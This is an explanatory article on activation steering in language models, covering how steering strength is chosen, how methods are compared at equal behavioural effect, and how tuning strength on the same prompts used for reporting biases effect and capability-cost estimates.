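# Setting steering strength and measuring its effect on the same prompts

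## Steering strength, equal effects and the prompts behind them

Activation steering is a technique for changing how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. Inside the model, text becomes long lists of numbers, its activations, which pass through a stack of layers before the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). To steer the model, a researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed vector to the activations there:

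h' = h + αv

Here, h is the model's activations without steering, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h' is the steered activations that the later layers receive. At α = 0 nothing changes, a larger α pushes the activations further along v, and a negative α pushes them in the opposite direction.

Researchers usually build v by running the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that show its opposite, averaging the activations in each group, and subtracting one average from the other. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of contrasting prompts and already treated the strength and the layer as settings to tune. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs, because averaging over many examples makes the vector less noisy. Its method is now a standard baseline for behaviours such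 as refusal and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user's stated opinions.

A steering vector sets a direction but not how far to push, and the same strength α can be a large push in one model and a small one in another. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) reports that the typical activation vector at the steered layers has a length of about 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 403 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper's steering vectors have length one, so α = 10 is a push larger than the whole activation in the Llama model and about 2.5% of it in the Gemma model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adjusts for this by reporting strength as a fraction of the typical activation size, but Raj still has to choose the setting separately for each model. Researchers have to choose α by looking at its effect on a set of prompts, and most of the problems start with that choice.

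### The response curve and the capability cost

A response curve shows the size of the behavioural effect at each steering strength. To draw one, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts at several strengths and records, for each strength, how many answers show the behaviour or how highly they score on it.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a simplified model to predict how the presence of a concept changes with steering strength, then tested the prediction on real models. For each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the target concept was present. As strength increased, the concept's presence mostly followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. At some layers and strengths, however, the most likely next token became punctuation, and the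 answers degenerated before the concept became dominant.

Other curves are less regular. Bhandari and Wade steered the length of a model's written reasoning. Steering towards longer answers worked gradually at first. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median rose from 203 to 258 tokens as α went from 0 to 40, but at higher strengths the text began to run on without stopping. Steering towards shorter answers had little effect, cutting length by between 12% and 30% across the four models before the output collapsed to nothing. The review of earlier work in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also includes concepts for which adding the vector produces the reverse of the intended effect. Whether a method can reach a chosen level of behaviour therefore has to be tested on each model.

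Steering also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers typically measure this capability loss on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, or on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. If cap(α) is the model's accuracy at strength α, the loss is cap(0) − cap(α).

The capability test has to be one that the intervention can disturb. If accuracy stays flat as strength increases, the intervention may be harmless, or the test may be insensitive to it. Bhandari and Wade had planned to use MMLU as their main test. They added the vector only at the last token position, and the model answered each question in a single pass, so the steering was applied only once per question. Accuracy stayed flat across the whole range of strengths. When they added the vector at every position instead, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out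 its working and the steering acts on every token it writes.

When a test does detect side effects, they generally increase with steering strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which combines eleven kinds of side effect into one score, methods with an adjustable strength generally did more damage as the target effect increased, at both model sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark in which increasing the strength steadily reduced instruction following for every method tested. The pattern is less clear at low strengths, where some interventions in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* slightly improved performance on things they were not aimed at.

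Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the damage from steering by cross-entropy, a standard score of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Near α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy grows with α². In their simplified model, the probability of the target concept changes roughly in proportion to α when α is small, although this is an inference from their formulas and they do not state it. Halving a small α therefore halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter, so turning down any method improves its apparent ratio of effect to damage.

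### Why researchers compare methods at equal effect

That makes it easy to produce an intervention that looks safe. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, warn that a method may preserve a model's usefulness "because it barely changes the model". The opposite mistake is to run a method at full strength and conclude that it is inherently destructive.

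*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, February 2026) shows how hard it is to judge a loss in performance when the effects differ. The researchers tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds internal features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values. This is similar to the formula above, but adjusts several directions at once. The researchers compared Auto Steer with asking for the behaviour in the prompt, and with doing both. They used 14 requested behaviours, such as being funny or concise, and 171 MMLU questions. Another language model scored how well each answer showed the behaviour, on a five-point scale.

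| Condition | Behaviour, Llama 8B | Accuracy, Llama 8B | Behaviour, Llama 70B | Accuracy, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no steering | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Prompting and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

The headline drops, from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger, compare steering with prompting. Compared with the unsteered model, steering loses about 18 and 12 percentage points. These losses are large and matter to anyone who uses the tool as shipped.

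The table does not show how much accuracy each method loses for the same change in behaviour. On the smaller model, Auto Steer raised the behaviour score by 0.56 over the unsteered model, almost three times the 0.20 increase from prompting. At a strength that raised the score by only 0.20, Auto Steer might lose far fewer than 18 points of accuracy, or it might not. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the vendor's recommended default strength, and they write that it remains unknown whether lower strengths could change behaviour while better preserving accuracy.

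Sometimes two methods can be compared without matching the size of their effects. On the smaller model, combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone and kept more accuracy, so Auto Steer alone is the worse choice at these settings. On the larger model, the combination produced less of the behaviour and lost less accuracy, so those two rows don't show whether it is a better method or only has a weaker effect.

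Bhandari and Wade cite this study as a reason to compare systems at matched behavioural effect instead of matched strength. Luo and colleagues also compare methods that disturb the activations by the same amount, which measures how much each method changes behaviour per unit of disturbance. Somebody who wants a less sycophantic model that can still do arithmetic needs to know how much a given reduction in sycophancy will harm the arithmetic. That requires comparing methods at the same behavioural effect.

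### How an iso-effect comparison works

An iso-effect comparison measures how much each method reduces a model's capabilities after all the methods have been tuned to the same behavioural effect. Bhandari and Wade used one to compare full-precision and compressed versions of the same models, but the same steps can be used to compare steering methods.

1. Choose the target effect, τ. It can be an absolute level, such as half of all answers showing the behaviour. Bhandari and Wade define it relative to the response curve, as a fraction of the largest effect observed. They try one half first, then 0.4, then 0.3, and accept the first level at which the full-precision model loses less than ten points of accuracy.
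2. Sweep the strength. Run each method on a set of prompts at a grid of values of α and record the effect at each, which traces out that method's response curve. The prompts used here are the calibration prompts.
3. Read off the strength α* at which each curve reaches τ. Every method gets its own α*, and the values can differ by any factor without that meaning much.
4. Measure capability at α* and compute cap(0) − cap(α*). Bhandari and Wade use 200 GSM8K questions for each condition. To save computing time they test capability only in the unsteered model and within two grid steps either side of the crossing, and interpolate between the tested strengths.

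The method with the smaller difference is better by this measure at that effect. The ranking could change at another τ, because the two methods' curves may cross.

The procedure also gives no result if a method never reaches τ, because there is then no α* at which to measure its side effects. This happened in Bhandari and Wade's experiment when they steered models toward shorter reasoning. No model reached even the lowest of the three target levels before its output collapsed.

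The two measurements in this procedure often use very different amounts of data. For reasoning length, Bhandari and Wade used 200 mathematics questions for each capability score but only about ten prompts for each point on the response curve, and they name the ten prompts as the factor limiting that part of their study. Readers look at the capability score, but it is measured at α*, which is chosen from the response curve. If ten prompts put the crossing in the wrong place, the 200 questions will give a precise estimate of how steering affects capability at the wrong strength.

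### Four jobs for data

An experiment of this kind uses data for four purposes: building the steering vector from examples, choosing the strength on a set of prompts, reporting the effect on the test prompts, and measuring capability on unrelated questions. Steering does not require a separate dataset for each purpose, so a researcher can use one file of prompts for several of them.

Raj uses separate examples to build the vector, choose the settings and test the result. For sycophancy, he uses 900 examples to build the vector, another 300 to choose the layer and strength, and a further 300 for the final test. He does not change the layer or strength after seeing the test results. He also measures capability on two sets of questions, for instance 1,500 from MMLU during selection and a different 1,500 afterwards. He needs both sets because he chooses the strength that produces the most behaviour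 while losing no more than one, three or five points of accuracy, rather than tuning to a fixed behavioural effect. Capability scores therefore help determine the strength and, like the behavioural scores, need to be checked on new data. Where behaviour alone determines the strength, one set of capability questions is enough.

Calibration leakage means using some or all of the prompts that were used to choose the strength as test prompts for reporting the effect. Other overlaps between these jobs can also cause problems. For example, a vector built from the test prompts may work unusually well on them. Sprejer and colleagues scored behaviour and accuracy on answers to the same 171 questions, so they used the same prompts to report the effect and measure capability. This is not calibration leakage, because they did not tune any strength on those questions.

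Test data can partly leak into the choice of steering strength even when researchers try to prevent it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models away from sycophancy and wrote that choosing the strength, α, on the test data "would inflate the results". They built their baseline vector from separate datasets and repeatedly split 300 evaluation questions at random into a tuning half and a test half, keeping both answer orderings of a question in the same half. They then took the strength that most often performed best across five tuning halves and tested it on three test halves. The two halves of each split share no questions, but a footnote discloses that 18 to 22 of the 150 questions in each test half also occur in the tuning half of another split, so those questions had a small influence on the chosen strength. Kelkar and colleagues reasonably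 describe the test questions as "largely held out" and say that they have not quantified how the overlap affected the results.

Total leakage is simpler and can happen without a mistake in the code. The researcher tunes the steering strength on a set of prompts until the effect reaches the target, then reports the level reached on the same prompts.

### Two methods at "50%"

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to compare two steering methods, A and B, using 20 prompts and a target effect of 50%. The researcher increases the strength of method A until 10 of the 20 answers show the behaviour, records that strength, and then does the same for method B on the same prompts. The results table has a row for each method and columns for capability loss and behavioural effect, and both rows list the effect as "50%".

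Written out, let yᵢ(α) be 1 if the answer to prompt i shows the behaviour at strength α, and 0 if it does not. The effect on the calibration prompts is

E(α) = (y₁(α) + y₂(α) + … + y₂₀(α)) / 20

The researcher chooses a steering strength, α̂, for which E(α̂) = 0.5, then reports E(α̂) as the effect. The reported effect would therefore be 0.5 for any method for which such a strength can be found. Tuning and measuring on 20 different prompts would probably change α̂, but the reported effect would still be 50%.

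The calibration run does show that each method can reach the target effect on these prompts, which is not guaranteed, as the attempts at shorter reasoning showed. It also gives the strength that each of the two methods needs to reach the target. These strengths are the outcome of the run, because the researcher fixed the effect in advance instead of fixing the strength and measuring the effect, as in an ordinary experiment. The effect shown in the table is therefore an input, although it appears in a column where readers expect a result.

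The exact tie suggests that the strengths were tuned on these prompts. If the researcher had fixed both strengths in advance, and each method truly produced the behaviour on half of all prompts of this kind, a method would show it on exactly 10 of 20 fresh prompts about 18% of the time, treating the prompts as independent. If each method got its own fresh 20, both would land on exactly 10 only about 3% of the time. Counts such as 8 or 13 would not be unusual. The usual error bar for 10 out of 20, roughly 22 percentage points either way, also does not apply to this "50%", because it describes how the count varies when the strength is fixed and the prompts change. In the tuned experiment, the strength is adjusted to cancel that variation.

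Readers want the column to give the held-out effect, which is how often the model would show the behaviour on new prompts under each method, with the strength frozen at the value the tuning produced. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) similarly defines the steering effect on unseen test data, but as the expected change in performance relative to the unsteered model. To get a change here instead of a level, one would subtract the unsteered model's rate. The held-out effect might be 50% for both methods, or it might be 50% for A and 40% for B. In the second case, the two capability losses correspond to different rates of the behaviour, so the comparison is no longer at equal effect, yet the table would look the same. How far the held-out effect tends to be from 50%, and in which direction, depends on the exact rule the researcher used to choose the strength.

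## How the rule for choosing a strength determines the error

If a researcher could run the steered model on every prompt of the kind under study, the share of answers showing the behaviour at each strength would trace out the true response curve, E(α). With only 20 prompts, or 200, the researcher gets a curve that also depends on which prompts happened to be in the file. From here on, a hat marks this measured curve, Ê(α), which is what the formula for the 20 calibration prompts calculated. Then

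Ê(α) = E(α) + ε(α)

where ε(α) is the sampling error at strength α. It is positive when the file has more than its share of easily steered prompts, and negative when it has fewer.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If a model shows a behaviour at a true rate p, the rate measured on n independent prompts then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 prompts and 3.5 with 200.

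The formula holds only if the prompts are independent. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raises the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Calibration prompts written from a handful of templates aren't independent either, and in the worst case 20 prompts from four templates give only as much information as four independent prompts.

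If a researcher fixes the strength in advance, the error ε at that strength averages zero over many random sets of prompts. A researcher who tunes the strength instead chooses it, as α̂, after looking at the measured curve Ê. That choice depends partly on ε, so the error at the chosen strength, ε(α̂), need not average zero. Its average is called the optimism, which is the average amount by which the effect measured on the calibration prompts exceeds the effect on new prompts at the same strength.

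Other sciences encountered this problem earlier. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues use "double dipping" to mean selecting something and then measuring it with the same data. They reviewed all 134 functional MRI papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008. At least one such analysis appeared in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. Because the distortion can be small, they did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong.

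The error depends on how the researcher picks the steering strength α̂. Even with the same prompts and model, it differs between interpolating to a target, choosing the strength with the largest effect, and stopping at the first strength that reaches the target.

### Interpolating to a target

Bhandari and Wade chose their strengths this way, by reading off where the measured curve reaches the target effect, τ. At that strength Ê(α̂) = τ, and putting this into the error model gives

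E(α̂) = τ − ε(α̂)

When a researcher chooses the strength whose measured effect equals a target, the effect on held-out prompts misses that target by exactly the sampling error, in the opposite direction. If the calibration prompts are unusually easy to steer and the measured curve is 8 points too high, a researcher aiming for 50% will choose a strength whose true effect is 42%.

Suppose first that the sampling error shifts the whole curve up or down by the same amount. Then ε is the same at every strength, so picking a strength cannot favour positive errors over negative ones. Over many files of prompts, ε averages zero and the held-out effect averages τ, so there is no optimism.

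The reported effect looks far more precise than it is. With 20 prompts, a reported effect of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. The true effect will be below 39% or above 61% about one time in three, and outside 28% to 72% about one time in twenty. With 200 prompts, the 95% range is 43% to 57%. A researcher who has no new prompts to test on can at least report this uncertainty with the held-out effect.

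The steepness of the curve doesn't affect the size of this miss. If the true effect rises by 4 points per unit of strength, an 8-point error moves α̂ by 2 units. If it rises by 1 point per unit, the same error moves α̂ by 8 units. The true effect is 8 points off in both cases. The slope does matter for the loss of capability, because that depends on the strength itself.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish between analyses whose assumptions distort the result and analyses whose assumptions determine it regardless of the data. The reported 50% is an example of the second kind. They also point out that fitting even a single number, such as a mean, absorbs some noise. Measurements lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, which is why statisticians divide by n − 1 instead of n when they estimate a variance. With only one measurement, the mean equals the measurement, so the deviation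 is always zero. Tuning to a target is similar, because the researcher adjusts one number and reports one average.

Sampling errors are not exactly the same at every strength, but an example suggests that this may not matter much for interpolation. In the example, each prompt has its own threshold strength, below which the model never shows the behaviour and above which it always does. The true rate at a random prompt's threshold is then equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. Twenty random prompts give 20 such rates, which divide that range into 21 gaps of equal average length. The sixth-lowest rate therefore averages 6/21, or 28.6%, and the seventh-lowest averages 7/21, or 33.3%.

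A researcher with a target of 30% needs 6 prompts out of 20 and can use any strength between the sixth and seventh marks. At the midpoint between those marks, the held-out effect averages 31%, so the reported 30% is slightly too low. For a target of 50%, the held-out effect at the midpoint between the tenth and eleventh marks averages exactly 50%.

### Taking the largest effect

Often the researcher has no target and keeps whichever strength produced the most of the behaviour. Raj did this with a limit on lost accuracy, and Kelkar and colleagues looked for the strength that most often performed best, though both then tested on other questions. If the researcher instead reports the score that led to the strength being chosen, that score will usually be too high, because a strength is more likely to be chosen when random error has raised its score.

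The arithmetic is simplest when K settings are equally good. Each measured effect is then the same true effect plus an error, and the reported effect is the true effect plus the largest of the K errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then

optimism = σ × √(1 − ρ) × c_K

where c_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

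The formula comes from splitting each setting's error into a part shared by all K settings, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that setting, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part averages zero and raises or lowers all K scores equally, so it doesn't affect which setting scores highest. The specific parts determine that, and the largest of the K specific parts averages σ√(1 − ρ) × c_K.

If five settings are equally good and each is measured on 20 prompts with an independent standard error of 11.2 points, choosing the highest-scoring one overstates its effect by 11.2 × 1.16, or about 13 points. A true effect of 50% would typically appear as 63%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the researcher ran all five settings on the same prompts, the overestimate falls to about 6 points.

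For a given set of errors, the error at the chosen setting is largest when all the settings are equally good, because the setting with the largest error then gets the highest score. If one setting is better than the others by much more than σ, it is chosen whatever the errors are, and its score is hardly inflated. Near-ties are probably common in steering, since many response curves flatten near the top and a sweep may include several strengths on the flat part.

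In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) tuned two kinds of classifier on random data. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples in two classes, and gave every sample 6,000 random numbers in place of gene measurements. The numbers had the same distribution in both classes, so all settings were equally good and no classifier could be expected to get more than half of new samples right. Varma and Simon scored each setting by cross-validation, which tests each sample on a classifier trained without it, and kept the setting with the lowest error.

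| Classifier | Numbers tuned | Average error of the winning setting | Average error on 20,000 new samples | Data sets with a gap above 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 1 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

Cross-validation gives a nearly fair score for a setting fixed in advance, so most of this gap comes from picking the lowest score. To explain this, Varma and Simon suppose that K equally good settings have independent errors that are as likely to be high as low. Then the chance that at least one setting looks better than it really is equals 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97% for five settings.

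Trying more options also inflates the best score. One experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two systems with the same true performance, about 60%, on 500 test items. One system's score is the best of three versions, and the other's is the best of anything from 3 to 50. The inflation grows roughly in proportion to √(2 log H), where H is the number of versions, and shrinks with the square root of the number of items. The expression √(2 log H) is an approximation for large H; for five versions it gives 1.79, while the exact c₅ is 1.16. The paper concludes that such a comparison "is partly measuring who searched harder". Similarly, a steering method tried at 50 strengths has more chances of a lucky score than one tried at five, although neighbouring strengths have correlated errors and so count for less than 50 separate tries.

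*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the inflation in systems that repeatedly generate candidate improvements and use a small set of items to decide which to keep. After 19 rounds, the gain on the selection items exceeded the gain on 300 held-out items by 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 points with 64 and 1.8 points with 256. A larger selection set greatly reduced the inflation, but the numbers do not carry over directly to steering because these loops make many more choices than a single sweep over strengths.

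Even when the measurements at every setting are fair, noise in them can lead to a worse choice of setting as well as an inflated score. Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrate this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They trained a classifier on a fixed set of examples and chose its two tuning parameters on a separate validation set, repeating the choice with 100 different validation sets. The measured error, averaged over these sets, closely followed the true error. But with 64 examples in each set, the measured error was lowest at quite different settings from one set to another, and the chosen settings produced anything from severely underfitted to severely overfitted models. With 256 examples, the choices clustered much more tightly around the best setting.

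Cawley and Talbot also tested a common shortcut, tuning the two parameters once on all the data and then estimating the error on parts of the same data. This made the error look lower on all thirteen standard data sets they tried, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The bias was far smaller than the 8 and 12 points in Varma and Simon's experiment, perhaps because Cawley and Talbot's data sets contained real patterns and most had several hundred examples or more. Still, in many cases it was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

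Selection can also make a real effect and a non-existent one look equally strong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all of their brain scans to pick out small volumes of tissue that responded differently between conditions, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A classifier could use the activity in those volumes to identify both the kind of object a person was looking at and the task they were doing, with more than 90% accuracy. Random numbers put through the same analysis gave equally good results. When the researchers selected the volumes using separate data, accuracy fell to about 75% for the object and to chance for the task.

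### Stopping at the first strength that reaches the target

A researcher can save computing time by starting at a low strength, raising it step by step and stopping as soon as the measured effect reaches τ. Unlike interpolation to a target, this rule can end the search too early at any step where the measured effect reaches τ by chance, and no later measurement can correct the mistake.

In a hypothetical search, the true rates of a behaviour at four successive strengths are 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. The researcher tests 20 prompts at each strength and stops at the first strength where at least 10 answers show the behaviour. If the errors at different strengths are independent, the binomial distribution gives the following chances.

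| True rate at this strength | Chance of at least 10 out of 20 | Chance that the search stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 40% | 24.5% | 21.5% |
| 45% | 40.9% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 23.1% |

The search reaches the fourth strength only if it fails at all three earlier ones, which has a probability of 0.878 × 0.755 × 0.591, or 0.39. It therefore stops earlier about 61% of the time. In those cases, the true rate averages about 41% and the measured rate about 55%. The measured rate averages more than 50% because the count that ends the search is sometimes 11 or 12 instead of exactly 10. A researcher who reports "50%" overstates the true rate by less, but the held-out effect is still too low.

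Smaller steps between strengths increase this optimism when the errors are independent. If the researcher also tries strengths with true rates of 37.5%, 42.5% and 47.5%, the search has six chances to stop early instead of three, and it ends before reaching the 50% strength about 89% of the time.

Using the same 20 prompts at every strength weakens the effect, because the errors then tend to move together. A set of prompts that is hard at 40% is probably also hard at 45%, so the second test isn't an independent chance of a high count. The threshold illustration is the extreme case, in which a prompt that shows the behaviour at one strength also shows it at every higher strength. The count therefore never falls, and if it is below 10 at the third strength, it was also below 10 at the first and second. The chance of stopping early is then the chance of at least 10 out of 20 at the third strength,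 which is 41% instead of 61%.

Small steps are also much less harmful in that case. If the researcher raises the strength almost continuously, the search stops at the tenth of the 20 thresholds, where the true rate averages 10/21, or 47.6%, so the measured 50% is 2.4 points too high. With 200 prompts, the search stops at the hundredth threshold and the error is about a quarter of a point. The hypothetical researcher who turned up methods A and B until 10 of 20 answers showed the behaviour was following this rule. If the prompts had thresholds, the researcher could have removed the bias by picking a strength midway between the tenth and eleventh.

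Real prompts need not have such thresholds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises with strength to a peak and then falls, and that the peak's position depends on the context. They see the same pattern in real language models. If a prompt's answer can switch to the behaviour and back, the count on a fixed set of prompts can cross the target more than once, and the first crossing may be a brief spike. Random sampling has a similar effect, since the model may show the behaviour in one answer and not in the next at the same strength. If every prompt had the same probability of showing the behaviour and the researcher sampled a new answer at each strength, the errors would be fully independent and reusing the prompts would offer no protection.

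### Variation between prompts and between answers

How much protection the shared prompts give therefore depends on where the sampling error comes from. Some prompts bring out the behaviour more readily than others, and a given prompt can also produce different answers when the researcher runs it again. Miller separates these two sources of variation. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer to prompt i shows the behaviour at some fixed strength. If the researcher samples r answers to each of n prompts and averages them, then

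variance of ε = (V_prompts + V_answers / r) / n

where V_prompts is the variance of pᵢ across prompts, and V_answers is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how unpredictable a single answer is. Taking more answers per prompt divides only V_answers. Taking more prompts divides both.

With one answer per prompt, V_prompts and V_answers always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. So at a 50% rate with 20 prompts, the standard error is 11 points however the variance is split between the two. The split matters when the researcher takes more answers per prompt. In an example of Miller's, the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V_prompts is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. Two answers per prompt then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. With 20 prompts, the standard error in this example would never go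 below 6.5 points.

Setting the model to always give its most likely answer does not solve this problem. Each prompt's answer stops varying, but each pᵢ becomes 0 or 1, and in Miller's even-spread example V_prompts rises from 1/12 to 1/4. All 11 points of the standard error then come from the choice of prompts. Running the same file again would give the same result, which might make the estimate look more precise than it is.

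Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that error bars from repeated runs of the same questions leave out the variation between questions. If a researcher collects new answers to the same prompts after tuning, the rate will move away from τ by however much the original answers were lucky or unlucky. But any luck in the choice of prompts stays hidden, because the prompts haven't changed.

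In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how much prompts differ in their response to steering. They used Llama2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about a different behaviour or attitude. They built a steering vector for each set from 250 examples and evaluated it on 500 others, in most experiments with a multiplier of 1. For each question, they calculated how much steering changed the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour. Because they did not sample answers, the spread in these changes within each set comes from the prompts.

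Steering moved the preference in the intended direction on average, but it moved it the wrong way for about a third of the prompts. That proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) had already found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that, for some concepts, spurious biases contribute substantially to how well steering works on each input.

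If a third of all prompts of some kind respond the wrong way, a random file of 20 will contain between six and seven on average, with a standard deviation of about two. One researcher's file could easily contain four and another's nine, and the two researchers would measure noticeably different response curves for the same vector. The experiment covers only one fairly old model and multiple-choice questions, so the proportion may differ for longer answers or newer models.

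The sampling error changes with strength when steering pushes some prompts towards the behaviour and others away from it, because the mix of prompts in the file then affects how steeply the measured curve rises as well as how high it starts. The errors at two neighbouring strengths are probably still similar, but the errors at a weak and a very strong setting may be only weakly related.

When two language models answer the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out of the difference between their scores, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. In Wang's measurements across many benchmarks, most of the remaining noise usually came from variation in each model's answers to the same question. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the noise due to questions was typically less than half as large as the noise due to answers. One model steered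 at two nearby strengths behaves like two very similar models, so averaging several answers per prompt should help a researcher find which strength has the larger effect, though it may help much less in measuring the size of that effect.

The following example combines this with Miller's even spread. It assumes that five strengths are equally good, each with a true rate of 50%, and that each prompt has the same pᵢ at all five.

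| Calibration data at each strength | Standard error of the measured rate | Optimism from taking the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 1 answer each | 11.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 20 prompts, 4 answers each | 7.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 80 prompts, 1 answer each | 5.6 points | 5.3 points |
| 20 prompts, 10 answers each | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 prompts, 1 answer each | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |

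The optimism here depends only on the total number of answers, because luck with the prompts raises all five scores together. The standard error of the rate also depends on the number of prompts. With 200 answers in total, using 20 prompts instead of 200 leaves the optimism unchanged but doubles the standard error. A researcher who interpolates to a target has only the standard error to worry about, so more prompts are better than more answers per prompt. If prompts react differently to different strengths, as the results of Braun and colleagues make likely, luck with the prompts no longer cancels out, and a researcher who takes the largest effect also needs more prompts.

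*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which averages out as data accumulate, from the effects of choices that stay fixed throughout a study, such as the scoring method. More data does not reduce these effects. If a language model judges the answers too generously, it can raise the measured rate on both the calibration prompts and new prompts, so the two rates could agree closely and both be wrong.

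## Why reused prompts can make one method look cheaper

Once a researcher has tuned two methods to the same effect, only their capability loss is left to compare, so any error in the matching shows up as a difference in capability loss. If the calibration prompts were unusually easy to steer with one method, the researcher reached the target effect at too low a strength. A lower strength usually does less damage, so the method appears to cause less capability loss than it would at the target effect.

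This can happen even when the capability score is accurate for the strength the researcher chose, because that strength produces less of the behaviour on new prompts than the results table shows.

### Converting an effect error into a cost error

Let C(E) be the accuracy that a method loses when its true effect is E. At the chosen strength, the measured effect equals the target τ, while the true effect is τ − ε. The researcher therefore measures C(τ − ε) and reports it as C(τ). If ε is small, the error in the reported cost is

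C(τ − ε) − C(τ) ≈ −C′(τ) × ε

where C′(τ) is the slope of cost against effect, meaning the extra accuracy lost for each extra point of behaviour. The cost error is roughly this slope times the effect error, and the minus sign means that overstating the effect understates the cost.

Suppose a method lowers accuracy by 10 points at a 50% effect, and the accuracy loss is proportional to the effect. Each point of effect then lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. If the calibration prompts overstate the effect by 8 points, the reported accuracy loss is 1.6 points too low. With 20 prompts, the standard error of the effect is 11.2 points, so the matching alone gives the accuracy loss a standard error of about 2.2 points. Adding more capability questions cannot reduce that part of the error.

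The steepness of the response curve made no difference to the size of the effect error, but it does affect the slope of damage against effect. That slope is the extra damage from a little more strength, divided by the extra behaviour gained. It is largest where the response curve has flattened out and the damage is still growing. At low strengths the slope can be negative, since some weak interventions in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* improved unrelated skills. In that case, overstating the effect would also overstate the damage.

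### One layer against five

Suppose methods A and B from the earlier example are equally good. Whichever layer the researcher steers, both lower accuracy by 10 points at a 50% effect, and the loss is proportional to the effect. The researcher tunes A at one layer. For B, the researcher tries five layers, uses 20 prompts to interpolate the strength that gives a 50% effect at each layer, measures the capability loss at all five strengths, and keeps the layer and strength with the smallest loss.

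All five layers have a measured effect of 50%, but their true effects differ because each measurement has its own sampling error. Cost is proportional to the true effect, so the cheapest layer is the one whose true effect is furthest below 50%. If the five errors are independent, the largest averages 11.2 × 1.16, or 13 points. On average, B then has a true effect of about 37% and a cost of about 7.4 points, while A has a true effect of 50% and a cost of 10 points. The table lists both methods at "50%" and shows B as 2.6 points cheaper, but reducing A's true effect to 37% would also lower its cost to 7.4 points.

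The optimism comes from choosing between layers by cost, which favours whichever layer the researcher has steered too weakly. Interpolating to a target only once does not cause it. The six settings (one for A and five for B) are equally good, so each is equally likely to have the lowest measured cost, and B looks cheaper than A five times out of six.

B could even be the worse method. If it truly lost 13.5 points at a 50% effect, its selected layer would still show an average loss of about 10 points, the same as A. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows a similar reversal in language model rankings. In its simulation, a weaker model family overtakes a stronger one because the weaker family's developer tests several variants privately and submits only the best, while the stronger family has a single entry.

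Random error in the capability scores widens the gap. Suppose the measured accuracy loss at each layer also has an independent standard error of 3 points, which is about right for 200 mathematics questions. B's layer with the smallest measured loss then appears to lose about 4.4 points less than A. Luck on the mathematics questions accounts for 2.8 of those points, and the low true effect accounts for the other 1.6. Testing the chosen setting on new mathematics questions would remove the 2.8 points but not the 1.6, because the model really does lose less accuracy at that strength.

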